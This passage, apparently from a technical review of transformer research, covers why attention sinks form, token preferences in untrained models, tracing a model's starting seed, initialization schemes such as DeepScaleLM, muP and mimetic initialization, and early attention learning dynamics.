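Averaging $i$ independent values divides their variance by $i$. The first token attends only to itself, so its attention output keeps the full variance, while the output for token 16 keeps a sixteenth of it. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) measured this decline in an untrained attention layer in *Transformers Are Born Biased*. They propose that training turns the first token into an attention sink because its output already stands out in size.

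To test this, they trained 12-layer LLaMA-style models and multiplied the attention output at position $i$ by either $\sqrt i$ or $\sqrt{i/2048}$. Both factors equalize the initial variance across positions. The uncorrected model developed attention sinks, the $\sqrt i$ model developed clearly fewer, and the $\sqrt{i/2048}$ model had almost none. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, changed little. On WikiText-2, it was 21.3 without a correction, 22.0 with $\sqrt i$ and 21.0 with $\sqrt{i/2048}$.

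The experiment shows that position-dependent scaling affects sinks, but it does not fully establish why. The two factors differ only by a constant, $\sqrt{2048}\approx 45$. If unequal variance were the whole cause, they should have worked equally well, so the overall size of the attention output seems to matter too. Both corrections also stay in place throughout training, so the test does not isolate the effect of variance at initialization.

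A later paper looks at how trained models recognize the first token. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, changed the attention mask of Llama-2-7B so that the token at index 10 could attend only to itself. That token became a new sink. In a second test, they left the mask alone and moved the token's attention output $o$ away from the average value vector $\mu$:

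$$o' = \mu + \lambda\,(o-\mu).$$

Larger values of $\lambda$ also turned the token into a sink, but multiplying the whole vector $o$ by $\lambda$ did not. Both interventions produced sinks in Llama-3-8B as well.

The trigger is how far the output lies from the average, and the control rules out vector length alone. This distance also explains how the account can apply to BOS, which is the same token in every text and so has no variance across texts in the first layer.

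Li, Jiang and colleagues trace the rest of the mechanism in Llama-2-7B:

1. The unaveraged output of the first token strongly activates a few neurons in an early feed-forward layer.
2. These neurons write very large values into a few entries of the residual stream. After normalization, one entry is 263 times the average size.
3. In the next attention layer, that entry determines the first token's key. The queries of many heads align with this key, so those heads attend to the first token.

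The interventions show what triggers a sink in a model that already has these neurons and queries. They cannot show why training produced them.

Fu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Needs to Focus*, fed models a single word repeated many times. The sink disappeared in Llama 2, which uses rotary embeddings, and in Bloom, which uses ALiBi, but remained in GPT-2. In Llama 2 and Bloom, the repeated tokens have identical values, so averaging them changes nothing and the first token no longer stands out. GPT-2 adds a different position vector to each token, so the first token still differs from the rest. These results fit the variance account of how models recognize the first token, but they don't settle what purpose, if any, the sink serves.

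### The over-mixing explanation

Barbero and colleagues argue that models learn attention sinks during training to limit mixing, the averaging that makes tokens alike. A head that attends to a sink with a short value vector leaves the other tokens almost unchanged. They also argue that deeper models and longer contexts need more sinks.

They support this with an upper bound on how strongly a change in token $i$ can affect token $j$ in the last layer. The bound multiplies the attention weights along each path from $i$ to $j$, then adds up these products over all paths. Attention that goes to the sink leaves less weight for the other paths, so the bound shrinks.

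Removing BOS from Gemma 7B's input, and with it the attention sink, made the effect of a one-word change, such as replacing "greatest" with "best", spread much further as it passed through the layers. Some of this may be general disruption, because removing BOS also puts the model in an unfamiliar situation. In a small model from the same study that had always seen BOS in first position, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

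Models trained with different context lengths, on 5 billion tokens each, reached similar final losses. Sinks were almost absent at a context length of 128 and became more common as the context grew. The variance account also predicts more sinks at longer lengths, because a longer context increases the contrast between the first token and a typical later one.

**Model size.** With a stricter threshold of 80% of the attention, 46% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B were sink heads, compared with 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. These models differ in width, number of heads and training as well as depth, so the comparison doesn't show that mixing caused the increase.

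Attention sinks formed at the first token in about 65% of heads even when models were trained without a BOS token at the start, compared with 91% when BOS always came first. The sink therefore doesn't need a special token, as both accounts would predict.

The scaling experiment by Li, Tong and colleagues separates the accounts somewhat better. Multiplying the attention outputs by $\sqrt{i/2048}$ equalizes their variance but also shrinks them, which reduces mixing, so both accounts predict fewer sinks. Multiplying by $\sqrt i$ also equalizes variance but enlarges the outputs. This should have produced more sinks if they formed only to limit mixing, but the model developed fewer. That favours the variance account, although training could have compensated with smaller output weights.

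Li, Jiang and colleagues also trained models of 152 million parameters with two changes to attention. Both suppressed sinks, but neither result distinguishes between the explanations, because each change affects both the variance and a head's use for a sink. The first replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which doesn't force the weights to add up to one. This equalizes the variance less directly and also removes the need to put unused attention somewhere. The second kept the softmax and normalized each head's output, which lowered the average validation loss over four seeds from 2.78 to 2.74. Normalization also prevents a head from producing a tiny output by attending to a short value vector, so a sink no longer works as an off switch.

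These small models show that good language modelling is possible without sinks, but they have only 12 layers, so they are a weak test of whether a much deeper model needs sinks to keep its tokens distinct.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that a softmax attention model must develop a sink to solve a certain task in which it should act only when a trigger is present. The result holds for any training procedure, so the initial variance cannot be the reason this task requires a sink. It could still influence which token becomes the sink.

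The variance account therefore best explains why the first token becomes the sink, while the over-mixing account best explains what a sink does for a trained model. The components that produce sinks also differ between architectures. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identifies a set of components that produce the sink in GPT-2 and finds that each is missing from at least one other model that still has sinks.

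### Preferred output tokens

Li, Tong and colleagues fed random token sequences to untrained models and recorded the top-ranked next token for each one. They kept the embedding and unembedding weights fixed, so the seed changed only the attention and feed-forward weights.

| Untrained model | Sequence length | Share of sequences with the same top token, seed 42 | Seed 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style, 12 layers | 64 | 2.60% | 3.00% |
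| GPT-2 style, 12 layers | 1,024 | 5.20% | 6.75% |
| GPT-2 style, 1.2 billion parameters | 1,024 | 6.35% | 10.20% |
| LLaMA style, 12 layers | 1,024 | 0.07% | 0.07% |

With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, an equal share would be 0.002% per token. The 1.2-billion-parameter model favoured the same token at every sequence length under seed 42, and a different token under seed 43. In the small GPT-2-style model, the favoured token under seed 42 changed with sequence length.

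The preference shows in how the untrained model ranks tokens, but even the top-ranked token gets little probability. At width 768 and with GPT-2's initialization, that token typically gets only about nine times an equal share, or roughly 0.02%.

Untrained models prefer certain tokens because asymmetric activations in their feed-forward layers, such as ReLU and GELU, produce outputs with a nonzero average. The next random matrix turns this average into a direction that all tokens share, even tokens from unrelated sequences. The vocabulary token whose unembedding vector lies closest to this direction then tends to be the model's top prediction. It was the most frequent prediction in 76 of 100 random models.

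Layer normalization strengthens the effect by making the inputs to GELU larger. GELU is nearly linear near zero, so it scales small positive and negative inputs by almost the same factor. Normalization raised the standard deviation of the inputs from about 0.011, well within this range, to 0.55, large enough for GELU's asymmetry to matter. An activation that is symmetric around zero, such as tanh, produced no shared direction.

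Attention cannot create a direction shared by unrelated sequences, but it amplifies an existing one. Averaging $n$ tokens preserves what they have in common and cancels much of the rest. If the vectors have a correlation of $\rho$ both within and between sequences, uniform attention raises the correlation between sequences to

$$\frac{\rho}{\rho + (1-\rho)/n}.$$

One ReLU layer produces a correlation of 0.32. Averaging over 128 tokens raises it to 0.98, while a second ReLU layer would raise it only to 0.49. This effect of averaging is also why longer sequences lead to stronger preferences.

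Li, Tong and colleagues checked the explanation by removing parts of a 12-layer GPT-2-style model and comparing the last tokens of different random sequences:

| Layers in the model | Average cosine similarity between sequences |
|---|---|
| Attention and feed-forward | 0.46 |
| Feed-forward only | 0.25 |
| Attention only | 0.0001 |

The attention-only model had no preferred output tokens either. Its attention layers make the tokens within a sequence alike, but the direction they converge toward differs between sequences. The values for the other two models are lower than in the two-layer calculation because skip connections preserve some of the original differences.

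The preference almost disappears in the LLaMA-style model, although Li, Tong and colleagues describe it as robust across architectures. The token that most often ranked first did so in only six to nine of 10,000 sequences, depending on seed and length, when chance would typically give four or five. This is likely because the SwiGLU activation multiplies its asymmetric part by a second random projection that is equally often positive and negative, so the outputs have no common average. Strong token preference is therefore a property of models with activations like GELU or ReLU rather than of untrained transformers in general.

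### Identifying a trained model's starting seed

Li, Tong and colleagues found that a trace of a model's starting weights remains after training, even though training completely changes the model's predictions. Their method, SeedPrint, tests whether two models share an origin. It feeds both models the same random inputs and finds which entries of each model's final hidden vector are largest on average. For each entry selected in both models, it computes the correlation between the two models' values across the inputs. If these correlations are significantly higher than those from unrelated random matrices ($p < 0.01$), SeedPrint classifies the models as related.

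SeedPrint was tested on 12-layer LLaMA-style models trained from four seeds on about 10 billion tokens. The seed set only the starting weights, and all runs used the same data in the same order. SeedPrint matched every trained model to its own starting weights, with $p$-values of 0.003 or less. In the four comparisons with another seed's starting weights, the $p$-values were 0.035 or more. Qwen-style models gave the same result.

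The trace also survived further training on different data. After one of the trained models was trained further on children's stories or program code, SeedPrint still linked it to its origin and rejected a model from another seed. In a test of public models, it linked Llama-2-7B to several descendants, including Code Llama, which had another 500 billion tokens of training. Because that test starts from a trained model, it shows that the models share an ancestor, not that SeedPrint can recover a random seed.

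SeedPrint made no errors in the seed comparisons, but these covered only a handful of pairs per architecture, so its error rate is uncertain. It also needs access to the models' hidden vectors and a candidate to compare with, so it cannot identify an unknown seed from a model alone.

The trace is weak. In a separate run, a model's correlations with its own starting state were small and overlapped with those for an unrelated seed, and the two could be distinguished only by combining evidence from many entries. SeedPrint also works on LLaMA-style models, which have almost no preferred output tokens. It measures how the hidden values vary from input to input, so adding a constant to them would not change the correlations. It therefore detects remnants of the untrained model's responses to its inputs, which need not include a lasting preference for particular tokens.

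Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, found that models trained on exactly the same data can be told apart by the text they write, even when they differ only in the random seed. The seed may also have changed the data order, so this finding alone does not show that initialization caused the differences.

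## Initialization schemes and what they change

An initialization scheme can change how much each layer of an untrained transformer adds to the residual stream, how widely the attention scores spread, and where the heads attend. Some schemes change only the starting weights. Others build a fixed factor into the model's computation that applies throughout training, so their results are not purely effects of initialization.

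### How much each layer adds

Noci and colleagues proved that residual scaling keeps tokens distinct at any depth if its squared strength $\alpha^2$ falls as $1/L$ in a model with $L$ blocks. GPT-2 scales the initial weights of its $2L$ residual layers by $1/\sqrt{2L}$, which varies with depth in the same way as $\alpha$.

The factor can also be a permanent part of the model. *NeoMME* (Lac and Wu, 2026) presents encoders for text and images that multiply the output of every attention and feed-forward layer by $1/\sqrt{2L}$, which is 0.17 for the model with 17 blocks and 0.16 for the one with 20. Putting the factor in the weights or in the computation gives the same result before training, but the choice matters under Adam, which moves every weight by a similar amount. In a 12-block GPT-2, the output weights start with a standard deviation of 0.004, so a step of 0.0005 is an eighth of a typical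 weight. If the weights start at 0.02 and the factor stays in the computation, the same step is a fortieth of a typical weight.

DeepScaleLM, the scheme of Kedia and colleagues, also scales the skip connection:

$$x \leftarrow \lambda x + \alpha F(x), \qquad \lambda^2+\alpha^2 = 1.$$

If $x$ and $F(x)$ are uncorrelated and both have variance 1, so does their sum. The harder part is to give $F(x)$ a variance of 1. For an input of variance 1 and a dropout rate of $p$, Kedia and colleagues derive these output variances:

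$$\text{feed-forward: } \frac{2d^2\sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2}{1-p}, \qquad\qquad \text{attention: } \frac{d^2\sigma_v^2\sigma_o^2\,r}{1-p}.$$

Here $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are the weight variances of the two feed-forward matrices, $\sigma_v^2$ and $\sigma_o^2$ are those of the value and output matrices, and $r$ is the correlation between tokens. Giving both feed-forward matrices a variance of $\frac1d\sqrt{(1-p)/2}$ makes the first expression equal to 1. The value and output matrices need larger weights when tokens are less alike, because averaging unrelated vectors produces a smaller vector. The scheme therefore estimates $r$ at the input from word frequencies, calculates how it changes from layer to layer, and sets the variances of the value and output matrices to match. A simpler version skips this calculation and gives these matrices the same variance as the feed-forward ones.

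Kedia and colleagues set the remaining parameter, $\alpha$, by $\alpha^2 = k/L$, where $k$ is a small constant. When they used $\alpha^2 = 0.1$ instead, gradients vanished during training. The layers' outputs had become correlated with the stream, which made the sum larger, and normalization then shrank the gradients. Two earlier schemes, DeepNorm and DS-Init, make the branches even weaker, with $\alpha^2$ falling as $1/L^{1.5}$ and $1/L^2$ respectively. This is more stable, but weight updates then change the output less as models get deeper. With $1/L$, neither the bound on gradient decay nor the response to updates depends on depth.

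Kedia and colleagues tested the scheme on BERT-style Post-LN models that were deeper but also narrower, which kept parameter count and computation roughly constant. The table gives perplexity on hidden words, where lower is better.

| Layers and width | Ordinary model | DeepScaleLM |
|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, width 1,024 | 14.2 | 15.5 |
| 48 layers, width 512 | 14.8 | 13.1 |
| 192 layers, width 256 | 17.2 | 12.9 |
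| 768 layers, width 128 | diverged | 18.4 |

DeepScaleLM made the 12-layer model worse, so its benefit is in making deeper models usable. A 96-layer Post-LN model still diverged when only the starting weights were changed, and it trained successfully only once $\alpha^2$ shrank with depth. The weights also mattered. Among 192-layer Pre-LN models that all used the residual scaling, perplexity was 38.2 with Xavier weights, 17.0 with DeepScaleLM's weights, and 17.9 with the simpler version. Kedia and colleagues attribute Xavier's higher perplexity to its larger query and key weights.

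### Starting each block at zero

A more extreme option is to start $W_O$ and the second feed-forward matrix at zero, so that every block of a Pre-LN model initially passes its input on unchanged. Tokens are then no more alike after the last block than after the embedding. Fixup, a 2019 method for training deep image networks without normalization, already set the last layer of each residual branch to zero.

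A model whose $W_O$ starts at zero can still learn. The gradient of $W_O$ combines the head's output with the gradient arriving from the residual stream, and neither is zero. The gradients of the query, key and value weights pass backward through $W_O$, so they are zero on the first step and become nonzero only after $W_O$ has changed. SkipInit and ReZero also start each branch's output at zero, by multiplying it by a learnable number that begins at zero. LayerScale uses a separate learnable factor for each entry of the output vector, with small starting values.

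*Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared output projections initialized at zero with random ones of standard deviation 0.02, using 2.9-billion-parameter language models with a range of attention designs. Starting at zero gave lower loss and perplexity, and the paper used it for all later experiments. The random projections were not scaled down with depth, as they are in GPT-2, so the comparison doesn't show whether zero is better than smaller random values.

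Kedia and colleagues did compare zero and near-zero starts with a depth-dependent factor, in much deeper BERT-style models:

| Scheme | Perplexity, 192 layers | Perplexity, 96 layers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleLM | 12.9 | 11.7 |
| LayerScale | 13.2 | 14.4 |
| SkipInit | 15.1 | 13.1 |
| DeepNorm | 14.4 | 13.4 |
| ReZero | diverged | diverged |

They suggest that a branch starting near zero slows early learning because it passes back only a weak gradient. In their own scheme, a learnable factor also did slightly worse than a fixed one, with a perplexity of 12.2 versus 11.7 at 96 layers. The evidence thus supports zero output projections at ordinary depth, but in very deep models the best results came from branches that started small and stayed active.

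### Scaling the attention scores

Attention scores that are too widely spread at initialization can make gradients explode. When Kedia and colleagues doubled the Xavier values for queries and keys in a 192-layer model, gradients grew 10,000-fold as they propagated back through the layers.

The maximal update parametrization, or muP, makes scores smaller than usual. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, designed it so that a learning rate tuned on a narrow model also works on a wide one. For hidden matrices, both the starting variance and Adam's learning rate are inversely proportional to the number of inputs. For attention, muP replaces the usual division by $\sqrt{d_k}$:

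$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{d_k}.$$

The usual division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ suits random queries and keys, whose dot products grow as $\sqrt{d_k}$. Training aligns queries with the keys they should match, so most of the products of their entries have the same sign and the dot product grows in proportion to $d_k$. Dividing by $d_k$ instead keeps these learned scores at a similar size in narrow and wide heads, but it makes the scores very small at initialization. With $d_k = 128$ and queries and keys of unit variance, the scores' standard deviation at initialization is 0.09, and a query that can attend to 1,024 tokens effectively averages over 1,016 of them.

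Yang and colleagues recommend starting the query weights at zero, which makes every attention score zero and attention exactly uniform. With random query weights, the initial scores vary more in a narrow test model than in the wide model it stands in for, so the two may train differently.

*An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (Lingle, 2024) tested both changes on 24-block language models. Each value below is the lowest validation loss over five learning rates.

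| Width | Divide by $d_k$ | Divide by $\sqrt{d_k}$ | Divide by $d_k$, zero queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3.695 | 3.758 | 3.694 |
| 512 | 2.953 | 2.962 | 2.949 |
| 2,048 | 2.511 | 2.525 | 2.510 |

Dividing by $d_k$ helped at every width and made the widest model more tolerant of high learning rates. At four times the best learning rate, that model's loss was 2.56, compared with 3.31 when dividing by the usual $\sqrt{d_k}$. But all heads had length 128, so the two rules differed only by a constant factor of about 11. The experiment therefore supports smaller scores but does not test how the divisor should change with head length. The factor also applies throughout training, so a better start may explain only part of the gain.

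Numerical precision also mattered. Under the usual rule, the narrowest model's best learning rate was too low for the wider models. With 32-bit activations and results averaged over three seeds, the narrowest model's best learning rate again matched that of the wider models, and its loss fell from 3.756 to 3.719.

Zero queries lowered the loss only slightly, from 3.695 to 3.692, in a repeat with three seeds at width 128. Lingle also used them in models of up to 10 billion parameters. The best learning rate from a coarse search on a 2-million-parameter model was also the best at full size, although a finer search showed a slight drift. There was no large model with random queries for comparison, so this run shows that exactly uniform attention is a workable start at that scale, but not that it is better than a random one.

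### Why exactly uniform attention can still learn

Setting the query weights to zero doesn't keep attention heads identical, unlike the zero start that keeps all units in a layer identical. At uniform attention, the query gradient depends on the key and value weights but not on the query weights, so it need not vanish when $W_Q = 0$. Each head has its own random keys and values, so its queries start to move in their own direction. muP replaces $1/\sqrt{d_k}$ with $1/d_k$, which changes only the size of the gradient.

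When $W_Q$ starts at zero, the key gradient is zero at the first step because it has $W_Q$ as a factor, and it becomes nonzero once $W_Q$ has changed. If the query and key weights both started at zero, neither would receive a gradient, and the head would attend uniformly throughout training. Combining zero queries with zero output projections only adds a short delay. The output weights change in the first step, the query and value weights from the second, and the key weights from the third.

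Uniform attention is a much safer starting point when the residual branches output little or nothing at initialization, because this keeps the token representations distinct. If they were identical, the queries would receive no gradient.

### Attention that starts near the identity

Another way to keep tokens distinct is to have each token attend mainly to itself. *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* (He, Martens and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach because its models have no skip connections to preserve differences between tokens. Trockman and Kolter (2023), in *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers*, describe the method as starting with a query-key product of zero and adding a controllable bias inside the softmax.

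Initializing the attention matrix to exactly the identity would prevent rank collapse but also stop attention from learning. The derivative of an attention weight $a$ with respect to its own score is $a(1-a)$, which is 0.09 if a token gives itself 90% of its attention, about 0.01 at 99%, and zero at 100%. An initial bias toward each token attending to itself must therefore leave some attention for other tokens.

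Shaped attention, which Noci, Li and colleagues introduced in *The Shaped Transformer* (2023), avoids this conflict by adding the identity outside the softmax:

$$A = I + \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{S}{\tau}\right) - \frac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top.$$

$S$ is the matrix of scores, and the temperature $\tau$ grows with the model's width. When $S/\tau$ is small, the softmax is nearly uniform and the last two terms almost cancel, so the result is close to the identity. The softmax is far from saturated, so the scores still receive a gradient.

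Giorlandino and Goldt point out that the original analysis of shaped attention has the drawback of removing layer normalization, which guards against entropy collapse by limiting the length of the token vectors. Their alternative, gain-controlled attention, keeps the normalization and subtracts only the average value vector from each attention output. Their theory predicts that this prevents rank collapse with either Pre-LN or Post-LN. In preliminary runs, 30-layer BERT-style models with gain-controlled attention trained in settings where those with ordinary attention failed.

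Schemes of this kind do not always produce better models. In Kedia and colleagues' tests, Value-SkipInit, which also comes from He, Martens and colleagues, reached a perplexity of 18.8 with 192 layers and 17.1 with 96, worse than every scheme in the table above except ReZero. However, those models had skip connections, which made Value-SkipInit less necessary.

### Mimetic initialization

Trockman and Kolter took their starting pattern from trained models. They examined a small vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens, after it had trained on the ImageNet image collection. In many heads, the diagonal of $W_QW_K^\top$ was clearly positive. The diagonal of $W_VW_O$ tended to be negative. Their mimetic initialization reproduces both features without any training:

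$$W_QW_K^\top \approx \alpha_1 Z_1 + \beta_1 I, \qquad W_VW_O \approx \alpha_2 Z_2 - \beta_2 I.$$

$Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are random matrices with entries of variance $1/d$. For vision models, Trockman and Kolter use $\alpha_1=\beta_1=0.7$ and $\alpha_2=\beta_2=0.4$. A singular value decomposition splits each product into its two factors. A head's queries and keys have $d_k$ dimensions, so its query-key product keeps only the $d_k$ strongest directions.

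The positive diagonal gives tokens a high score with similar tokens, above all with themselves. If the model adds sinusoidal position vectors, neighbouring positions also have similar vectors, so heads start out attending to nearby patches. The effect of the negative diagonal is easiest to see when each token attends only to itself. Ignoring normalization, the layer then computes

$$x + x(\alpha_2 Z_2-\beta_2 I) = (1-\beta_2)\,x + \alpha_2\,xZ_2,$$

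which weakens the token's old content and mixes in a random transformation of it. When a head also attends to neighbours, it subtracts part of their content. Trockman and Kolter suggest that this resembles an edge detector, a useful starting point for vision.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy after 100 epochs rose from 86.1% to 90.8% for a model with width 192, 12 layers and three heads. With width 384 and six heads, it rose from 84.4% to 92.2%. On ImageNet, the gain depended on the training recipe. The small model improved from 67.8% to 71.9% with a 150-epoch recipe designed for convolutional networks, but only from 72.1% to 72.7% with a 300-epoch recipe designed for vision transformers.

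Further CIFAR-10 tests changed one part at a time:

| Starting point | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full mimetic initialization | 91.4% |
| Attention weights and position vectors from a model trained on ImageNet | 91.2% |
| Positive instead of negative diagonal in $W_VW_O$ | 89.7% |
| Random instead of sinusoidal position vectors | 88.7% |
| Sinusoidal position vectors only | 87.4% |

Copying the trained attention weights worked no better than the simple formula, which suggests that much of the trained weights' value as a starting point for CIFAR-10 comes from this coarse structure. Imposing the structure on only one of the two products gave 89.2% or 87.2%, but the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which product matters more.

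The benefit was smaller for language. Trockman and Kolter found that the pattern was less clear in GPT-2 and often had the opposite signs. They still used the signs from vision but retuned the strengths, which lowered perplexity on WikiText-103 from 28.9 to 28.2.

Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2024) extended the approach beyond attention in *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall*. They applied it to Mamba, an architecture that compresses earlier text into a memory of fixed size. They initialized its layers to retain information for longer and behave like a simple form of attention, and they correlated the matrices that act as queries and keys. Within a few hundred training steps, a four-layer Mamba learned to copy strings twice as long as those it trained on with reasonable accuracy, whereas earlier work had reported needing tens of thousands of steps. The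 longer memory accounted for nearly all of the improvement in the first version of Mamba, while the second version also benefited from the correlated matrices. Part of Mamba's known weakness at copying was therefore due to difficulty in training rather than a limit on what its memory can hold.

### Choosing residual strength and score size together

Giorlandino and Goldt show how to choose the two settings jointly before training. In their models, the skip connection multiplies the stream by $a$ before a layer adds its output. With Post-LN, this is the same as multiplying the layer's output by $1/a$, because normalization removes the common factor.

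The calculation follows the tokens' scaled squared length $q$ and scaled dot product $p$ through one block at a time. For a Post-LN block, it goes as follows:

1. Compute the entropy-collapse threshold $\beta_c$ from $q$ and $p$, and from it the sum of squared attention weights, $Y$, which is 0 below the threshold.
2. Add the attention output, using value weights of variance $\sigma_v^2/d$. The new squared length is $\sigma_v^2\,(p+(q-p)Y) + a^2q$, and the new dot product is $(\sigma_v^2+a^2)\,p$.
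3. Normalize by dividing both by the new squared length. Now $q = 1$, and $p$ is the token similarity.
4. Do the same for the feed-forward layer, using the known effect of ReLU on correlation, and normalize again.

Repeating this for every block gives the similarity at the end of the model. Doing so over a grid of values for $a$ and $\beta$ produces a trainability diagram. Rank collapse occurs where the skip connection is too weak for the model's depth, and entropy collapse occurs where $\beta$ exceeds $\sqrt2$, the threshold in the first layer. Models should train in the remaining region, where $\beta$ is small and $a$ is large.

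Below the threshold, each attention layer multiplies the odds $p/(1-p)$ by $1+\sigma_v^2/a^2$. Giorlandino and Goldt used $\sigma_v^2 = 0.2$ in their test runs. With $a=1$, the odds grow by 20% per block, or by a factor of about 56,000 over 60 blocks. With $a=2$, they grow by 5% per block, or by a factor of about 19 over the same depth. If the tokens start out perpendicular, the feed-forward layers supply the initial similarity.

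Applying the four steps to the settings of their BERT-style training runs, which used width 600 and six heads and made one pass through TinyStories, gives these final similarities:

| Regime | Blocks | $\beta$ | Skip strength $a$ | Predicted final similarity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank collapse | 60 | 0.02 | 1 | above 0.999 | failed to train |
| Trainable | 60 | 0.02 | 1.5 | about 0.93 | trained |
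| Trainable | 60 | 0.02 | 2 | about 0.73 | trained |
| Entropy collapse | 12 | 1.8 | 1, 1.5 and 2 | – | failed to train |

The model with a token similarity of about 0.93 still learned, so tokens can become very similar before training fails. The diagram does not predict which trainable setting will reach the lowest final loss. Pre-LN models also need a separate threshold for each layer, because the residual stream grows with depth.

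### Use in recent models and the size of the gains

Recent published recipes combine several of these ideas. Liu, Peng and colleagues keep GPT's standard deviation of 0.02 for most weights and set only the output projections to zero. Lac and Wu combine the factor $1/\sqrt{2L}$ with query-key normalization, which rescales every query and key to a fixed length before the dot product. After the usual division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, untrained scores have a standard deviation of about 1, however large the query and key weights are. Without further learned scaling, no score can exceed $\sqrt{d_k}$ at any point in training, which is 8 in their models because $d_k = 64$. These models have at most 2.9 billion parameters, and developers of the largest current models rarely publish their initialization schemes.

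For models of ordinary depth with Pre-LN, better initialization improves final quality only slightly. In Kedia and colleagues' GPT-style models, DeepScaleLM lowered perplexity from 11.6 to 11.5 at 12 layers and from 10.4 to 10.2 at 24. With Post-LN, it lowered the 12-layer model's perplexity from 12.7 to 11.5, matching Pre-LN.

The largest gains are in trainability, which can improve quality indirectly by making deeper models practical. Kedia and colleagues trained a standard 12-layer BERT and a 48-layer DeepScaleLM model with 10% fewer parameters on 64 billion tokens, about 30 times the usual amount for models of that size. The deeper model still had lower perplexity (7.8 versus 8.3) and answered more questions correctly on a reading test for middle-school students (74.0% versus 71.1%).

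Mimetic initialization seems mainly to reduce the training time and data needed. Its ImageNet gain shrank from about 4 points to about half a point under the longer recipe, although that recipe also differed in other ways. The Mamba result is clearer evidence of faster learning, since the same architecture learned to copy in far fewer steps.

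## How attention leaves the uniform state during training

Query and key weights receive weak gradients when attention is uniform, yet trained models develop heads that attend to a few specific tokens. Mathematical results on how this change happens come from simplified models with one attention layer. Measurements of full language models mostly show when attention becomes concentrated, and provide less evidence about why.

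### Why values move before attention scores

Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, analyze a regression task in which only a few positions matter. Each sequence has $n$ independent random tokens, and the target is

$$y = \sum_k A_k\,x_{p_k} + \text{noise}.$$

The matrix $A_k$ determines what the token at position $p_k$ contributes, and its norm $m_k$ measures that position's importance. The matrices are orthogonal to one another. The model has one attention layer. Each head has a value matrix $V$ and one score $s_j$ per position, and the scores are trained directly rather than computed from queries and keys.

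Suppose that attention starts out uniform and the values start at zero. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the first changes are

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = \frac1n\sum_k A_k, \qquad \frac{ds_j}{dt} = 0.$$

The values start to move because the average of all tokens contains a small part of each relevant one. The scores stay where they are because every value is still zero, so shifting attention would not change the output. After a short time $t$, $V$ has grown to $(t/n)\sum_k A_k$. Carrying the expansion one step further gives

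$$s_j(t) \approx \frac{t^2}{2n^2}\left(m_j^2-\overline{m^2}\right),$$

where $m_j$ is the importance of position $j$ (zero if it is irrelevant) and $\overline{m^2}$ is the average of $m_j^2$ over all positions. The values therefore grow in proportion to $t$, but the scores only in proportion to $t^2$. Compared with an irrelevant position, a position that is twice as important gains score four times as fast, so attention moves toward the most important position first.

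The loss can barely improve while attention is uniform. With $n$ positions, even the best values remove only $1/n$ of the error that a perfect model would remove, which is about 8% for 12 positions and 0.1% for 1,024.

A standard transformer starts with random values instead of zero, so its scores do receive a gradient on the first step. But those values are unrelated to the task, so the gradient is as likely to lower the score of a relevant position as to raise it. Adam would make the steps larger without correcting their direction. In a full model, the argument therefore explains why attention can't become useful until the values do, but it does not prove that the scores stay constant.

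### How heads take up patterns one after another

Yüksel and colleagues also trained actual one-block transformers with three heads. In their task, the next token depends on the previous 12, which form three groups of four that differ in influence. Attention started out uniform, and then all three heads concentrated on the most influential group, with some attention left on the second. Later, one head moved to the second group, and eventually each head attended to a different group. The model's predictions changed in the same order, first coming close to those of a transformer that sees only the last four tokens, then one that sees eight, and finally one that sees all 12.

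Yüksel and colleagues call the first phase competitive and the second cooperative. For the regression model, they prove that identical heads all converge to the most important position, provided that their values and attention already favour it slightly. Each of the $H$ heads then supplies $1/H$ of that position's contribution. Heads that start a small distance $\varepsilon$ apart stay close together for a time of at least

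$$\frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{2c},$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends on the task. Reducing the initial difference from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles this guaranteed time.

When a head leaves the shared pattern, its values also change before its attention scores. The head attends almost entirely to one position, so its scores hardly respond to training, but its values can still begin to learn the second pattern. At first this adds an error, because the head applies the new values mainly to the old position. The other heads cancel the error by learning the opposite values. As the departing head shifts its attention to the second position, both the error and the correction shrink. The same opposing values appeared in a simplified transformer trained on the original next-token task.

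The proof that the departing head reaches the second pattern assumes that the other heads adjust instantly and that this head has already moved slightly in the right direction. The stages themselves are more robust, since they persisted when Yüksel and colleagues removed layer normalization and residual connections and merged the query and key matrices into one.

In the stripped-down model, with values starting at zero, reducing the initial scale of the random attention matrices slowed learning. When these matrices also started at zero, the heads were identical and the model learned only the first pattern. With muP's zero query weights, however, the heads still differ.

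### How small differences between heads grow

In *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026), the heads must find a token by its content instead of its position. One token in each sequence contains a signal, while the others are pure noise. Each head has a single trainable vector, and a token's score is its dot product with that vector. The model averages the heads' outputs and must reproduce the token with the signal. It has no value matrices to train, so it can improve only by changing how the heads attend to the tokens.

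In the main example, the signal has one component with a fixed direction and another whose sign changes at random from one sequence to the next. Aligning with the fixed component helps every head on every sequence, but aligning with the changing one helps on half the sequences and hurts on the rest. Aligning with the changing component therefore helps overall only if different heads take opposite signs.

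Sagitova and colleagues prove that training has two phases when the token dimension $D$ is large:

- **Unspecialized phase.** All heads move together toward the average signal. This takes a time that does not grow with $D$ and a number of samples proportional to $D$.
- **Specialization phase.** The heads separate along the remaining directions. This begins after a time proportional to $\log D$ and needs on the order of $D\log D$ samples.

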